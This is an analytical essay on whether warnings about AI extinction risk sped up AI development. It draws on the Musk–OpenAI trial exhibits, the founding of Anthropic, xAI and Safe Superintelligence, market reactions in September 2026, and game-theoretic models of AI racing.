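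Altman testified that OpenAI was started partly out of a belief that no one person should control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are" (AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026)). This suited his case, in which he accused Musk of wanting control, but it agrees with what he wrote in 2015. He and Musk were worried at least as much about who would own the technology as about machines escaping human control, and they didn't need safety campaigners to tell them about Google's wealth or its purchase of DeepMind. The warnings seem to have convinced them that AI mattered enormously, and Google gave them a reason to act at once.

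### The lawsuit and what came out of it

Musk sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had betrayed OpenAI's charitable purpose by turning it into a moneymaking company. The trial opened in Oakland on 27 April 2026. On 18 May the jury took two hours to find that he had sued too late, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed his claims. The jurors did not rule on the merits (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*), so no court has decided what the founders intended. Musk vowed to appeal (PBS, *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The exhibits are still useful because they show what the founders said to each other before the lawsuit.

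OpenAI's founders paid more and more attention to competition. In February 2016 Musk told his colleagues it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them, and called for "a high sense of urgency". By December he thought that making OpenAI a non-profit might have been a mistake, because DeepMind was moving very fast and OpenAI's people felt less urgency. OpenAI (2024) published the February email in its account of its dispute with Musk, along with a July 2017 memo by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and leading researcher. Sutskever wanted to expand OpenAI's cluster from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible. He expected hardware spending to grow exponentially each year, and thought AGI might require less than $10 billion of hardware.

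Later that month Musk forwarded a newspaper article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop," he wrote, and suggested that this might be another reason to change course. Brockman agreed and outlined a path in which the non-profit would become a for-profit and then, at an unspecified date, a government project. They now feared China as well as the company they had seen as their rival two years earlier.

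The founders also came to fear each other. In September 2017, during negotiations over a for-profit company in which Musk would have held about 51% of the shares, Brockman and Sutskever told him that the structure could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They reminded him that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an AGI dictatorship, and that they had all worried about Hassabis becoming the dictator. In January 2018, Musk told the others that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". He stopped funding OpenAI and left its board in February. A year later, OpenAI set up a for-profit arm that capped investors' returns.

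Money was a motive for at least one founder. *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) quotes Brockman's diary, in which he asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to 1 billion?" Under questioning, he said the mission came first and reaching $1 billion was a secondary motivation. By the time of the trial, his stake was worth about $30 billion. Brockman said he had been thinking about what a for-profit company might pay him, so the entry is weak evidence about his motives in 2015, when he was joining a charity. In his draft of the launch announcement, Musk warned recruits that the pay was low compared with what others would offer.

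### The Open Philanthropy grant

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that took AI risk seriously and funded research on it, granted OpenAI $10 million a year for three years. The foundation's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board (Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017)). The blogger Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, counted the $30 million as more than all of the foundation's other AI safety grants combined. He thought OpenAI mainly gained a public endorsement from a funder known for worrying about AI.

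Critics often cite the grant as safety money that built a leading AI company. A commenter in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, says it is a misunderstanding to think that OpenAI might not have existed without the foundation. According to the commenter, Altman would have loved the foundation to join in but had no problem if it didn't. The dates support the commenter, since OpenAI was already more than a year old when the foundation made the grant.

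The grant may still have mattered in the year it arrived. Musk had usually given $5 million a quarter, or $20 million a year, and in August 2017 he told the manager of his family office to keep holding back the next payment. The grant's $10 million a year replaced half of what OpenAI was losing from him. Sutskever had estimated in a memo that the 5,000-processor cluster would cost $12 million, plus $5–6 million to run over the next year, so $10 million would have paid for more than half of it. But OpenAI was already hoping to raise well over $100 million, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. The grant could at most have helped OpenAI through a difficult period between Musk and Microsoft, both much richer backers.

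Karnofsky might have slowed OpenAI's shift towards commerce. In September 2017 one of Musk's advisers reported that Altman had said Karnofsky was "irked by the move to for-profit" and might offer more money if OpenAI stayed a charity. OpenAI needed more money than donations were ever likely to provide, and it changed its structure anyway.

### Anthropic

Dario Amodei and six other OpenAI employees later left to do better than OpenAI, and founded Anthropic in 2021. According to a New York Times report that Willison quotes, a senior scientist who went on to form Anthropic had first joined other researchers in asking OpenAI's board to push Altman out, and they left when that failed.

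Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, of $124 million, and contributed $25 million of it himself. Another early backer was Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and a major donor to causes connected with effective altruism, a movement to find the most effective ways of doing good. Anthropic is the most direct example of a public warning leading to a company, because Yudkowsky's posts convinced Tallinn of the danger and Tallinn then helped fund a new AI developer. Tallinn had also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about AI's risks, three years after backing DeepMind.

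Amodei's motives are harder to establish, because no lawsuit has made Anthropic's early correspondence public. At OpenAI he had led the effort to train GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, on 10,000 processors, partly on the argument that safety research needed more capable models. As Ngo understands it, Amodei also wanted to increase OpenAI's lead over China. *What just happened?* accuses him of racing on OpenAI's behalf and so helping to create the problem he now says he is solving by racing on Anthropic's behalf. Ngo adds that people at Anthropic sometimes justify their work as research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and sometimes as a way to beat OpenAI or China.

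Anthropic's founding probably added less to AI development at first than one might expect from its funding. Its founders were already building some of the world's most capable language models at OpenAI and would presumably have continued there. They created a second team with its own money and computers when they left, but they also took experience away from OpenAI.

### xAI and Safe Superintelligence

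In February 2023, three months after ChatGPT came out, Altman wrote to Musk that his public attacks on OpenAI hurt. Musk apologised but said that "the fate of civilization is at stake". Early that year he also signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute that asked all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months before training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. He started his own company, xAI, in March 2023, according to OpenAI's timeline, and announced it four months after signing the letter.

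A person can sincerely want everyone to stop developing AI and still want to compete if nobody does, but a latecomer would also gain from a pause that let him catch up. Musk has warned about AI for so long that it is hard to believe he made up the fear for business reasons. By 2023, though, he also had a grudge against OpenAI and an obvious commercial opportunity, both of which OpenAI's lawyers stressed at the trial. His company, xAI, brought new money into the field. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* put xAI's value at about $97 billion and noted that it had recently merged with SpaceX. But ChatGPT had already shown by 2023 how much AI could earn, so Musk hardly needed a warning to see the attraction.

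Sutskever joined the board's attempt to dismiss Altman in November 2023, then withdrew his support. He testified that he did so because he thought OpenAI would be destroyed. In 2024 he left and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which planned to build safe superintelligence as its only product. He held about $4 billion in vested OpenAI shares when he turned against Altman, so he is unlikely to have founded the company mainly to get rich. A company with nothing to sell avoids the pressure to rush out products. But it still competes with other AI companies for researchers and chips, and if they believe it is close to superintelligence, they have a reason to hurry.

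### Whether rivalry hurried ChatGPT

These companies influenced one another through the people they hired as well as through their products. DeepMind paid fairly little attention to OpenAI's early language models because its leaders expected AGI to come from AI that learned by acting in simulated worlds. In 2019 Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher, moved from OpenAI to DeepMind. According to a passage from Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine*, quoted in *What just happened?*, Irving knew that OpenAI had unreleased models more than ten times the size of GPT-2, and he urged his new colleagues to do better. In 2020 he and a colleague began work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. Restraint in public statements would not have prevented this, because DeepMind learned how serious the competition was from a new employee.

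By the autumn of 2022 OpenAI had more rivals. Reid Hoffman, one of its early investors, had co-founded the AI company Inflection, and Sutskever told colleagues that he felt betrayed. Altman replied that OpenAI could now ask new investors for a "soft promise" not to fund competitors. OpenAI's leaders were also worried about Stability AI, which had released a popular image generator, Stable Diffusion, for anyone to download.

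On 1 October Altman wrote to the board that OpenAI should soon release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, "before Stability or someone else does". He thought this would discourage others from releasing equally powerful models and that it "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded". Willison (2026) posted the passage after the lawsuit made it public. In a discussion of Stability, Mira Murati, a senior OpenAI executive, had objected to rushing out a model within weeks, whatever the consequences, because of what a competitor might do. Altman's plan seems to have lapsed, since he said in February 2025 that OpenAI was still discussing whether to release its models for download.

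Altman's email complicates the argument about acceleration. He proposed giving away a capable model to scare investors away from newcomers. This might have reduced the number of competitors, which is one of the benefits people hoped for from a careful leading company, but it would also have helped anyone who wanted to build on the model.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and accounts differ on what prompted it. Forbes, in a passage Willison quotes, reported that OpenAI had shelved the chatbot that autumn to work on more specialised products, then returned to it in November after those products failed to catch on inside the company and Stable Diffusion and similar tools had drawn a lot of attention to AI. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in the Atlantic in 2023 that rumours had spread inside OpenAI that Anthropic was developing a chatbot, and that the leadership then told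 employees to launch one within weeks. Musk's lawyers linked the launch to Microsoft, which they said had told Altman that OpenAI needed $100 million in revenue to secure its next $10 billion investment. They had an interest in making OpenAI look greedy, but the talks with Microsoft had begun that summer, so the timing is consistent with their account.

These explanations are compatible. If the Atlantic's is correct, Anthropic, a company founded for the sake of caution, hurried OpenAI without releasing anything. Anthropic had already developed its assistant, Claude, and Ngo credits the company for not releasing it before ChatGPT. That restraint gained little time if OpenAI heard about the work and rushed to get ahead of it. But Stability and Microsoft were also pressing OpenAI, and neither was founded because of warnings about AGI.

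Nobody at OpenAI seems to have expected ChatGPT's success. Brockman told Forbes that "none of us were that enamored by it", but it gained a million users in five days. *What just happened?* calls the launch "one of the most acceleratory events in the history of AI" because it drew many billions of dollars into the field.

### "Better us than them"

Torres makes the broadest accusation against the founders. In the Salon article, Torres argues that without the people who warn about extinction "there probably wouldn't be an AGI race right now at all", and compares them to someone who drills a hole in a boat and then asks to be made captain. The article shows convincingly that the same few people kept turning up as writers, conference organisers, investors and founders. The conclusion is less convincing, because Torres doesn't consider what Google, Facebook or anyone else would have built without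 them. Torres also counts investments and jobs along with books and blog posts, although Tallinn could have published all his warnings without investing in Anthropic.

The founders usually argue that less careful people would otherwise have led AI development. A rough calculation shows the appeal of this argument. Suppose a group of founders think there is a 90% chance that someone else will build AGI if they stay out, and a 20% risk of catastrophe if someone else does. The risk from staying out is then 0.9 × 0.2, or 18%. If they think they could build AGI themselves with a risk of only 10%, then by this calculation they should go ahead.

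That comparison assumes that founding a company guarantees the founders will build AGI first. Suppose instead that someone is now certain to build AGI, but the founders have only an even chance of getting there first. Suppose also that competition makes both sides less careful, raising the risk to 15% if the founders win and 25% if their rival does. The total risk is then (0.5 × 0.15) + (0.5 × 0.25), or 20%, which is worse than staying out. The numbers are made up, but the answer depends on whether a new company replaces a careless one or competes alongside it. OpenAI and Anthropic both added to the number of competitors, since neither replaced the company that came before it.

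Ngo's *What just happened?* disputes the premise that someone else would have done the same work anyway. He argues that the most likely "someone else" at the time was another group of researchers who also said they were working for safety and defended their work the same way. If so, the justification was circular, and the groups might have done better to agree among themselves to wait. Ngo worked at two of these companies and includes himself in the criticism, which makes him more credible than a hostile outsider. He also recalls Altman arguing that faster progress would be safer because it would use up an overhang of idle computing power. Ngo stopped believing this when he learned that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would add to the overhang.

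But an agreement among these groups would not have bound everyone. Computing power was steadily getting cheaper, so Ngo himself rejects a claim in Hao's book *Empire of AI* that large language models could only have come from OpenAI. He also says he isn't confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world, though he is confident that people who tend to bring about the opposite of what they intend shouldn't be trusted with great power.

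Another defence is that safety-minded founders changed how the industry behaves. The court documents offer a partial test of this. In October 2015 Altman proposed a safety board that would act as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous, and the next month he promised to write a similar rule into the bylaws. OpenAI later had a joint safety board with Microsoft to review its models. But Tasha McCauley, a former director, testified that Altman had not told OpenAI's own board about ChatGPT before its release, and had not disclosed that a test of GPT-4 had gone ahead in India without the joint board's review. She named both among the reasons the directors dismissed him in 2023. Altman returned within days, and McCauley and another director who had voted against him lost their seats. A company with no interest in safety might never have set up such checks, but at OpenAI they failed when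 they conflicted with the chief executive.

Some people also responded to the warnings by holding back, and they are much harder to count because they don't appear in histories of the people who founded AI companies. A researcher commenting on *What just happened?* says that in early 2023 their group discussed several ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to write out their reasoning. The group published none of it and continued its theoretical work, and then had trouble keeping staff and raising money. Another commenter could probably earn ten times as much by improving AI's capabilities, but doesn't want to help cause human extinction.

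## How publicity moves money and talent

A company that builds large AI models needs a lot of money and many researchers, whatever its founders believe about the danger. If publicity about AI safety attracts more of either, it could speed up AI development even if it inspires no one to found a company. Nobody has measured this effect for AI, but social scientists have measured a similar one in medicine, where patients' groups campaign for a bigger share of the US research budget.

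### Campaigns for medical research

*Disease Politics and Medical Research Funding* (2012), by the sociologist Rachel Kahn Best, compares advocacy groups' lobbying spending on 53 diseases over 19 years with federal spending on research into each disease. Every extra $1,000 of lobbying was associated with about $25,000 more research money the following year. The campaigns also led politicians to see patients, more than scientists, as the people the research budget was meant to help, and to compare diseases by research dollars per death.

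Deepak Hegde and Bhaven Sampat studied how lobbying for research money works in *Can Private Money Buy Public Science?* (2015), using data on hundreds of rare diseases from 1998 to 2008. Congress seldom orders the National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research, to spend a set amount on one disease. But congressional committees write reports urging the agency to pay more attention to particular diseases, and these requests are known as soft earmarks. Diseases with more lobbying got more soft earmarks, and diseases with soft earmarks tended to get more research money.

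Both studies found only associations, because neither could assign lobbyists to diseases at random. A promising new treatment, for example, might attract both campaigners and government money. Best's ratio of 25 to 1 probably also overstates the effect of lobbying, because groups that hire lobbyists usually also have volunteers, fundraising walks and sympathetic press coverage, none of which appears in the lobbying figures. Still, the campaigning very likely had some effect on the budget.

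The finding applies only partly to AI. Patients' groups ask for research, and when they succeed, they get it. People who warn about AI mostly ask for restraint, so an investor who responds by funding a new AI company does the opposite of what they want. The closest equivalent of a cancer campaign would be a campaign for research on making AI safe, and Best's results suggest that it could raise a lot of money. Some of that research might accidentally speed up AI, as critics say RLHF did. OpenAI's founders fit the medical pattern better than most campaigners do, because they argued that the right response to the danger was to build the technology carefully, and they asked donors to fund that work.

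Politicians can support research because voters care about it, but private investors generally want a return, so a warning has to persuade them that AI will be profitable as well as important.

### Doom as advertising

Some critics think warnings about AI help to promote it. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, responded in Undark that "doomsaying is great marketing". He argued that people who believe a technology could end human existence will also believe that those building it are doing something important. Businesses and schools, he said, will worry about being left behind, and American politicians may conclude that they can't let China get there first.

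As a second motive, Calo suggested that discussing a distant catastrophe costs a company much less than dealing with the errors, bias and job losses its products already cause. He thought most of the signatories were genuinely concerned, and accused none of them of lying. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) records that other critics have been harsher, dismissing talk of extinction as "criti-hype", meaning criticism that exaggerates the powers of the thing it criticises. The paper lists whether AI companies gain from such talk among the questions on which people still fundamentally disagree.

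In *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares reply to the charge. They point out that researchers with nothing to sell, including themselves, were warning about AI years before today's companies existed. They say they told Altman and Musk that founding OpenAI seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger, and advised Amodei against making models ever larger. They also argue that whether a warning is profitable doesn't affect whether it is true.

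That is a good answer to anyone who thinks corporate publicists invented the danger. It doesn't settle whether warnings attract money, because sincere warnings can attract it too, perhaps more effectively. In the earlier Bayesian example, a warning that might have been marketing influenced the investor far less than one that seemed informative. An independent academic is harder to dismiss as a salesman than the head of an AI company is.

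Executives' statements to different audiences give some evidence of whether they think talk of danger attracts money. Yudkowsky and Soares note that Altman wrote a blog post in 2015 about the threat to humanity's existence, but left that threat out when he listed his concerns for Congress in 2023. He mentioned privacy, children's safety, accuracy, disinformation, cybersecurity and the economy instead. They take this as a sign that the companies play the danger down. But Congress can regulate a company, so an executive has a reason to sound less alarming there than in front of investors.

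A pitch to investors is therefore more revealing. In April 2023, TechCrunch reported on an Anthropic fundraising document. The company planned to spend $1 billion over 18 months on a model ten times as capable as the strongest then available, and it predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for others to catch. Anthropic discussed safety openly in public, but in these passages it appealed to investors with the model's power and the race against competitors. Both could attract an investor who had never heard that AI might cause human extinction.

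### Share prices in September 2026

If warnings from executives work as advertising, investors should value AI companies more highly after hearing them. AI stocks fell on Monday 14 September 2026, after a weekend in which Amodei called for a slowdown in AI development and Altman and Musk supported him. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, closed down 3.4%, and SoftBank, a Japanese company with a large stake in OpenAI, lost 10.7% in Tokyo (Choe, 2026, *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier*). Some accounts put SoftBank's loss at 13%, its lowest point during the day (Stanciuc, 2026, *SoftBank slides as it borrows $11.87bn more for OpenAI*). The South Korean memory-chip makers SK Hynix and Samsung fell by more than 6% and 4% respectively (CNBC figures relayed by Ifeng, 2026, *US tech leaders call for slower AI development, AI shares fall worldwide*). ASML, a Dutch company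 that makes chipmaking equipment, fell 6% (The News International, 2026, *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown*).

OpenAI and Anthropic weren't listed on a stock exchange, so they had no public share price. Musk's SpaceX, which by then included xAI, was listed, and its shares fell 2% after he agreed with Amodei.

To judge how much of a fall like this comes from the news, economists use an event study. They first estimate what the share would have done on an ordinary day, given what the whole market did, and then subtract that from what it actually did:

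abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α is the share's usual daily drift, which is close to zero, and β measures how strongly the share responds to the market. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 0.5% that Monday. Suppose, for illustration, that Nvidia's β were 2 and its unexplained daily movements had a standard deviation of 2%. Nvidia would then be expected to fall about 1%, leaving an abnormal return of about −2.4%. It would do at least this badly on about one trading day in nine, so the Nvidia figure alone would prove very little. The method also slightly understates the effect, because Nvidia is so large that its own fall dragged down the index.

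More shares in the S&P 500 rose than fell. Among software companies whose shares had tumbled earlier on fears of AI competition, Intuit rose by 5.5%, Adobe by 5.3% and Autodesk by 7.8%. In morning trading, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta gained between 1% and 2% while chipmakers fell, according to *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026). The analyst Gil Luria explained that Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta buy the chips, so if progress slowed, they could stop building data centres and collect the profits from those they already had, while Nvidia would lose its customers' orders.

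That is roughly what one would expect if investors thought AI development might slow down. Other bad news doesn't easily explain it. Oil had jumped because of fighting in the Middle East, the yield on ten-year US government bonds briefly touched 5%, and traders saw an 88% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates that week, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026). But higher borrowing costs usually hurt software shares too, and Intuit and Autodesk rose. Trading in Tokyo and Seoul had also finished before New York opened, so that morning's scare in the US bond market can't have caused the losses in those two cities.

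SoftBank's fall is harder to interpret because Altman said, in an interview released on the Saturday, that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026. He cited current worries about safety and called it "an ill-advised moment to go public" (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). OpenAI had filed confidentially in June for a listing, and a delay meant that SoftBank would have to wait longer to turn its stake into cash. Investors disliked that prospect even without a safety scare. On 26 June, after reports that OpenAI might postpone its listing, SoftBank and chip-related shares had led a 4% fall in Tokyo's main index, although some investors were also taking profits after a record-setting rally (News On Japan, *Nikkei Tumbles As AI Rally Reverses*).

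An event study can't separate the effects of two announcements that reach investors over the same weekend. *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026) was published on the same Saturday as Amodei's essay. An event study also can't separate the effects of Amodei's two claims, that AI was becoming dangerously powerful and that companies should slow down. The first claim might have raised share prices while the second lowered them by more, which would hide a real advertising effect in the total. A cleaner test would need an executive to say that AI is dangerous, without proposing any response, on a day with no other major news about AI companies.

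Even so, the episode counts against the simplest version of the marketing claim. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares that autumn, yet Amodei chose to say something that sent AI shares down around the world. A company that cared only about its valuation would probably have waited until after the sale. Roytburg reports that the analyst Dan Ives expected a slowdown to help the leading companies' competitors, although a cynic could argue that it would protect the leaders. Ives thought that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, Meta and other developers would use the time to catch up, and China wouldn't slow at all.

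The share prices measured investors' expectations of profit, which are only indirectly related to the pace of AI development. A lower share price makes it more expensive for a company to raise money by selling shares, and if the price stays low for long enough, the company may build less. Share prices don't reflect a decision by a founder or a defence ministry to start a laboratory after reading Amodei's essay, because neither has publicly traded shares.

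### Whether prices recovered

SoftBank's shares were already recovering on the Tuesday, according to *Japan's Nikkei rises on SoftBank gains* (2026), a Reuters report in Al Bayan. Nvidia reached a record high on 2 October, less than three weeks after the fall, according to dpa-AFX's *AKTIE IM FOKUS* (2026). The S&P 500 set a record four days later.

Nvidia's record share price doesn't show that investors decided the warnings didn't matter, because other news may have raised the price, and it might have been higher still without the warnings. *Nvidia shares hit a record high* (Ma, 2026) reports that Nvidia had just added $150 billion to its share buyback programme. American employers had also created far fewer jobs in September than economists expected, which made an October rise in interest rates less likely. Investors did have some reason to dismiss the warnings. Luria had pointed out on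 the first day that no laboratory had announced a halt to training, and said that until they did, "they're not actually slowing down".

Effects are harder to detect with an event study over longer periods, because random price movements accumulate. If the standard deviation for one day is 2%, then for the 14 trading days from 15 September to 2 October it is 2% × √14, or about 7.5%, which is too much noise to detect a lasting effect of 2.4%.

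There is also little sign that funding for AI companies stopped. Stanciuc reports that SoftBank had secured a loan of $11.87 billion to invest in OpenAI, more than the $10 billion it had sought. Roytburg reports that Z.ai, the Chinese company whose GLM-5.3 model rivalled Mythos at finding software flaws, raised $5 billion the same weekend. Lenders and investors had probably agreed to both deals before Amodei published his essay, so the deals show how much money was already committed, not that anyone dismissed the essay.

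Anthropic went ahead with its planned stock market debut, which could become the largest in history, and published the prospectus on 26 October, six weeks after its chief executive had called for a slowdown. AI-related shares rose in Tokyo the next day. Xinhua's *Tokyo stocks rebound on easing AI concerns* (2026) reports that analysts credited the growth in sales and customers shown in the prospectus.

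AI shares fell badly that autumn, but investors had other reasons. By 22 October SoftBank had lost half its peak value, which Business Standard's *SoftBank Group's market value halves from its peak as AI fears grow* (2026) attributed to borrowing costs, debt and stiffer competition in AI. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *'Doesn't answer the big questions'*, reported that the S&P 500 lost about $8 trillion in value between 6 October and 20 November as investors came to doubt that the spending on AI would ever pay off. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned during this period, and when the company reinstated him on 23 November its shares jumped 33% in a day, nearly ten times the size of the move on 14 September. The rally soon faded, and two days later SoftBank's shares sank to their lowest since July 2025, according to Morningstar's *SoftBank Group Shares Tumble to Lowest in Over a Year*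 (2026). Compared with these swings, the reaction to three of the most powerful people in the industry asking for a slowdown looks modest.

### Investment after the 2023 pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which Musk signed, is another test of how investors respond to calls for restraint. It drew more than 30,000 signatures and extensive press coverage, as Bristow and colleagues recount, but no leading laboratory paused.

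Investors didn't pause either. Anthropic raised $450 million in May 2023, and Reid Hoffman's company Inflection raised $1.3 billion in June. On 25 September, three days after the requested six-month pause would have ended, Amazon said it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2024* estimated that private investment in generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, was $25.2 billion in 2023, about eight times the 2022 total. Total private investment in AI fell by about 7%, so investors were moving money towards the systems that the letter had described as too dangerous to scale up.

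The investment boom was under way before the letter came out. ChatGPT had appeared in November 2022, Microsoft had announced its multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January 2023, and OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days before the letter. A critic of publicity could argue that investors learned from the letter which systems were powerful and put money into them, but anyone who wanted to know whether language models were any good could already try one. In terms of the earlier calculation, most investors were closer to the person who already gave the technology a 90% chance than to the sceptic at 5%, so they had little to learn from a warning.

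The comparison with 2022 can't isolate the letter's effect for the same reason. That would require knowing how much would have been invested in 2023 if ChatGPT had existed but the letter had not, and nobody has found a convincing way to estimate this. The figures do rule out that the letter frightened so many investors that funding collapsed, but they are compatible with a small effect in either direction.

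Nvidia's market value first passed $1 trillion on 30 May 2023, the day the one-sentence statement on extinction came out, but the timing was a coincidence. Nvidia had forecast record sales six days earlier, its shares had jumped by about 24% the day after the forecast, and they were still climbing. Customers were ordering chips faster than Nvidia could make them. Someone who didn't know this could mistake the coincidence for proof that warning of doom is great marketing.

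### Who goes to work at AI companies

Publicity might matter more for recruitment than for investment. A researcher who reads that AI will decide humanity's future may want to work on it, and the companies building it have the best-paid jobs and the newest models. Landau-Taylor complained of a pipeline from the safety movement into these companies. Bristow and colleagues report a similar complaint from critics who care more about AI's present harms. These critics say that people worried about catastrophe have been good at recruiting university students, and that their message helps the corporations doing the harm to recruit.

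No leading AI company publishes figures on why its staff joined, and there is no reliable estimate of the share who came because of worries about safety. The history of OpenAI and Anthropic shows that some people did, including some important ones.

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences about AI's long-term effects. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Believing in the danger evidently doesn't keep people out of the field, but the survey doesn't show that it drew them in, since many could have become worried after choosing their careers.

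MATS, a programme that trains people to do AI safety research, has better figures. Its *Alumni Impact Analysis* (2024) surveyed 157 former participants, and 72 replied. About 78% of those said they were now working on alignment or on ways of controlling AI systems, and only one reported working on capabilities, meaning making AI more powerful. But people working on capabilities may have been less inclined to reply, and respondents described their own jobs. Someone who trains Anthropic's models to follow instructions might fairly call that alignment, though it also makes the product more useful. MATS also selects people who are keen on safety research, so its survey is weak evidence about engineers who read a frightening article and applied to OpenAI.

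Some staff who worry about AI safety leave the industry, some stay in their jobs, and some move to a competitor. Estrada reports that the calls for a slowdown in September 2026 followed the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic and who said he was leaving the industry over safety. The same week, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%, but stayed in his job. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligent AI, resigned in May 2024 because he thought safety had taken second place to products, and joined Anthropic within weeks. Moves like his barely change how many people are building AI.

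Even a perfect count of safety-minded recruits wouldn't measure how much publicity speeds up AI development, because a company that can't hire one person usually hires another. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, 200 of whom came because of safety publicity. Without the publicity, it would have filled 160 of those places with people who are 90% as productive and left 40 empty. It would have lost the equivalent of 16 researchers through lower productivity and 40 through vacancies, a total of 56, or 5.6% of its research staff. If it could have filled all 200 places with people who are 90% as productive, the loss would have been only 20, or 2%.

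These invented figures treat researchers within each group as interchangeable, but the top researchers aren't. In 2015 Altman planned to attract many of the best fifty or so researchers in the world, and losing even two or three of them could have hurt OpenAI more than losing dozens of ordinary recruits. If so, publicity would have affected recruitment most in those early years, when few people took AGI seriously and a small laboratory with a frightening mission could stand out. By 2026 the companies could also offer fame and very large salaries, so a graduate could easily want to work at one without fearing that AI would end the world.

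## How a warning changes a rival's decision to start

An actor with plenty of money and researchers still has to decide whether to start an AI project. That decision depends partly on what it expects its competitors to do, so the same warning can deter one actor and lead another to start.

### One warning, opposite decisions

Suppose a company or government is considering an AI project that would cost 10 (in billions of dollars, say). Building the technology first would be worth 100 to it, and it would lose 100 if a rival built it first. In a catastrophe, it would lose 1,000, whoever was responsible, and nobody would get the prize. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first, and if only one builds, that one wins.

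Before the warning, the actor sees a 5% chance that the technology is feasible and hasn't thought about catastrophe. If the rival stays out, starting is worth (0.05 × 100) − 10 = −5, compared with 0 for doing nothing. If the rival builds, doing nothing is worth 0.05 × −100 = −5. Starting is then worth −10, because winning and losing are equally likely and cancel out, leaving only the cost of the project. Starting leaves the actor 5 worse off in both cases, so it stays out without needing to guess the rival's plans.

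Then a respected researcher warns that AI may come soon and escape human control. The actor now thinks there is a 30% chance that the technology is feasible and a 20% chance of catastrophe if anyone builds it.

| | Rival stays out | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Actor stays out | 0 | 0.3 × (0.8 × −100 + 0.2 × −1,000) = −84 |
| Actor starts | 0.3 × (0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × −1,000) − 10 = −46 | 0.3 × (0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × −1,000) − 10 = −70 |
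| Gain from starting | −46 | +14 |

Starting creates a new danger only if the rival stays out. If the rival is going to build anyway, the expected loss from catastrophe is 0.3 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 60 whether or not the actor starts. By joining, the actor loses 10 but avoids an expected loss of 24 from the rival's victory.

Before the warning, neither competitor had a reason to start. After it, each does best by copying the other, so both starting and both staying out are stable outcomes. Both competitors prefer staying out together (a payoff of 0 each) to racing (−70 each), but neither wants to be the only one to hold back. A competitor that is unsure what its rival will do should start if the probability p that the rival starts satisfies 14p > 46(1 − p), or p above about 77%.

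Only the news about feasibility encourages the actor to start. If the researcher had raised the actor's estimate to 30% without mentioning danger, starting would have gained 20 whatever the rival did. The warning would therefore make starting less attractive to someone who already believed the 30% estimate and had thought only about the prize. By 2026 many potential builders were in roughly that position.

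The level of danger needed to deter an actor also depends on the rival. A lone builder stays out if the chance of catastrophe is above about 6%, but one facing a determined rival stays out only if it is above about 67%, assuming that joining the race adds no risk of its own.

That proviso matters because two competitors in a hurry may both take less care. If the actor's entry raises the chance of catastrophe to c, starting is worth −300c − 10, which is worse than the −84 from staying out once c exceeds 74/300, or about 24.7%. An increase of less than five percentage points from the original 20% would therefore make starting a mistake, even against a rival who is certain to build.

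### How competition affects care

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much care competitors take once they are racing. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster.

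A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad to the team as a disaster.

The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and each extra win is worth s × e to it. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

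s = µ/(en)

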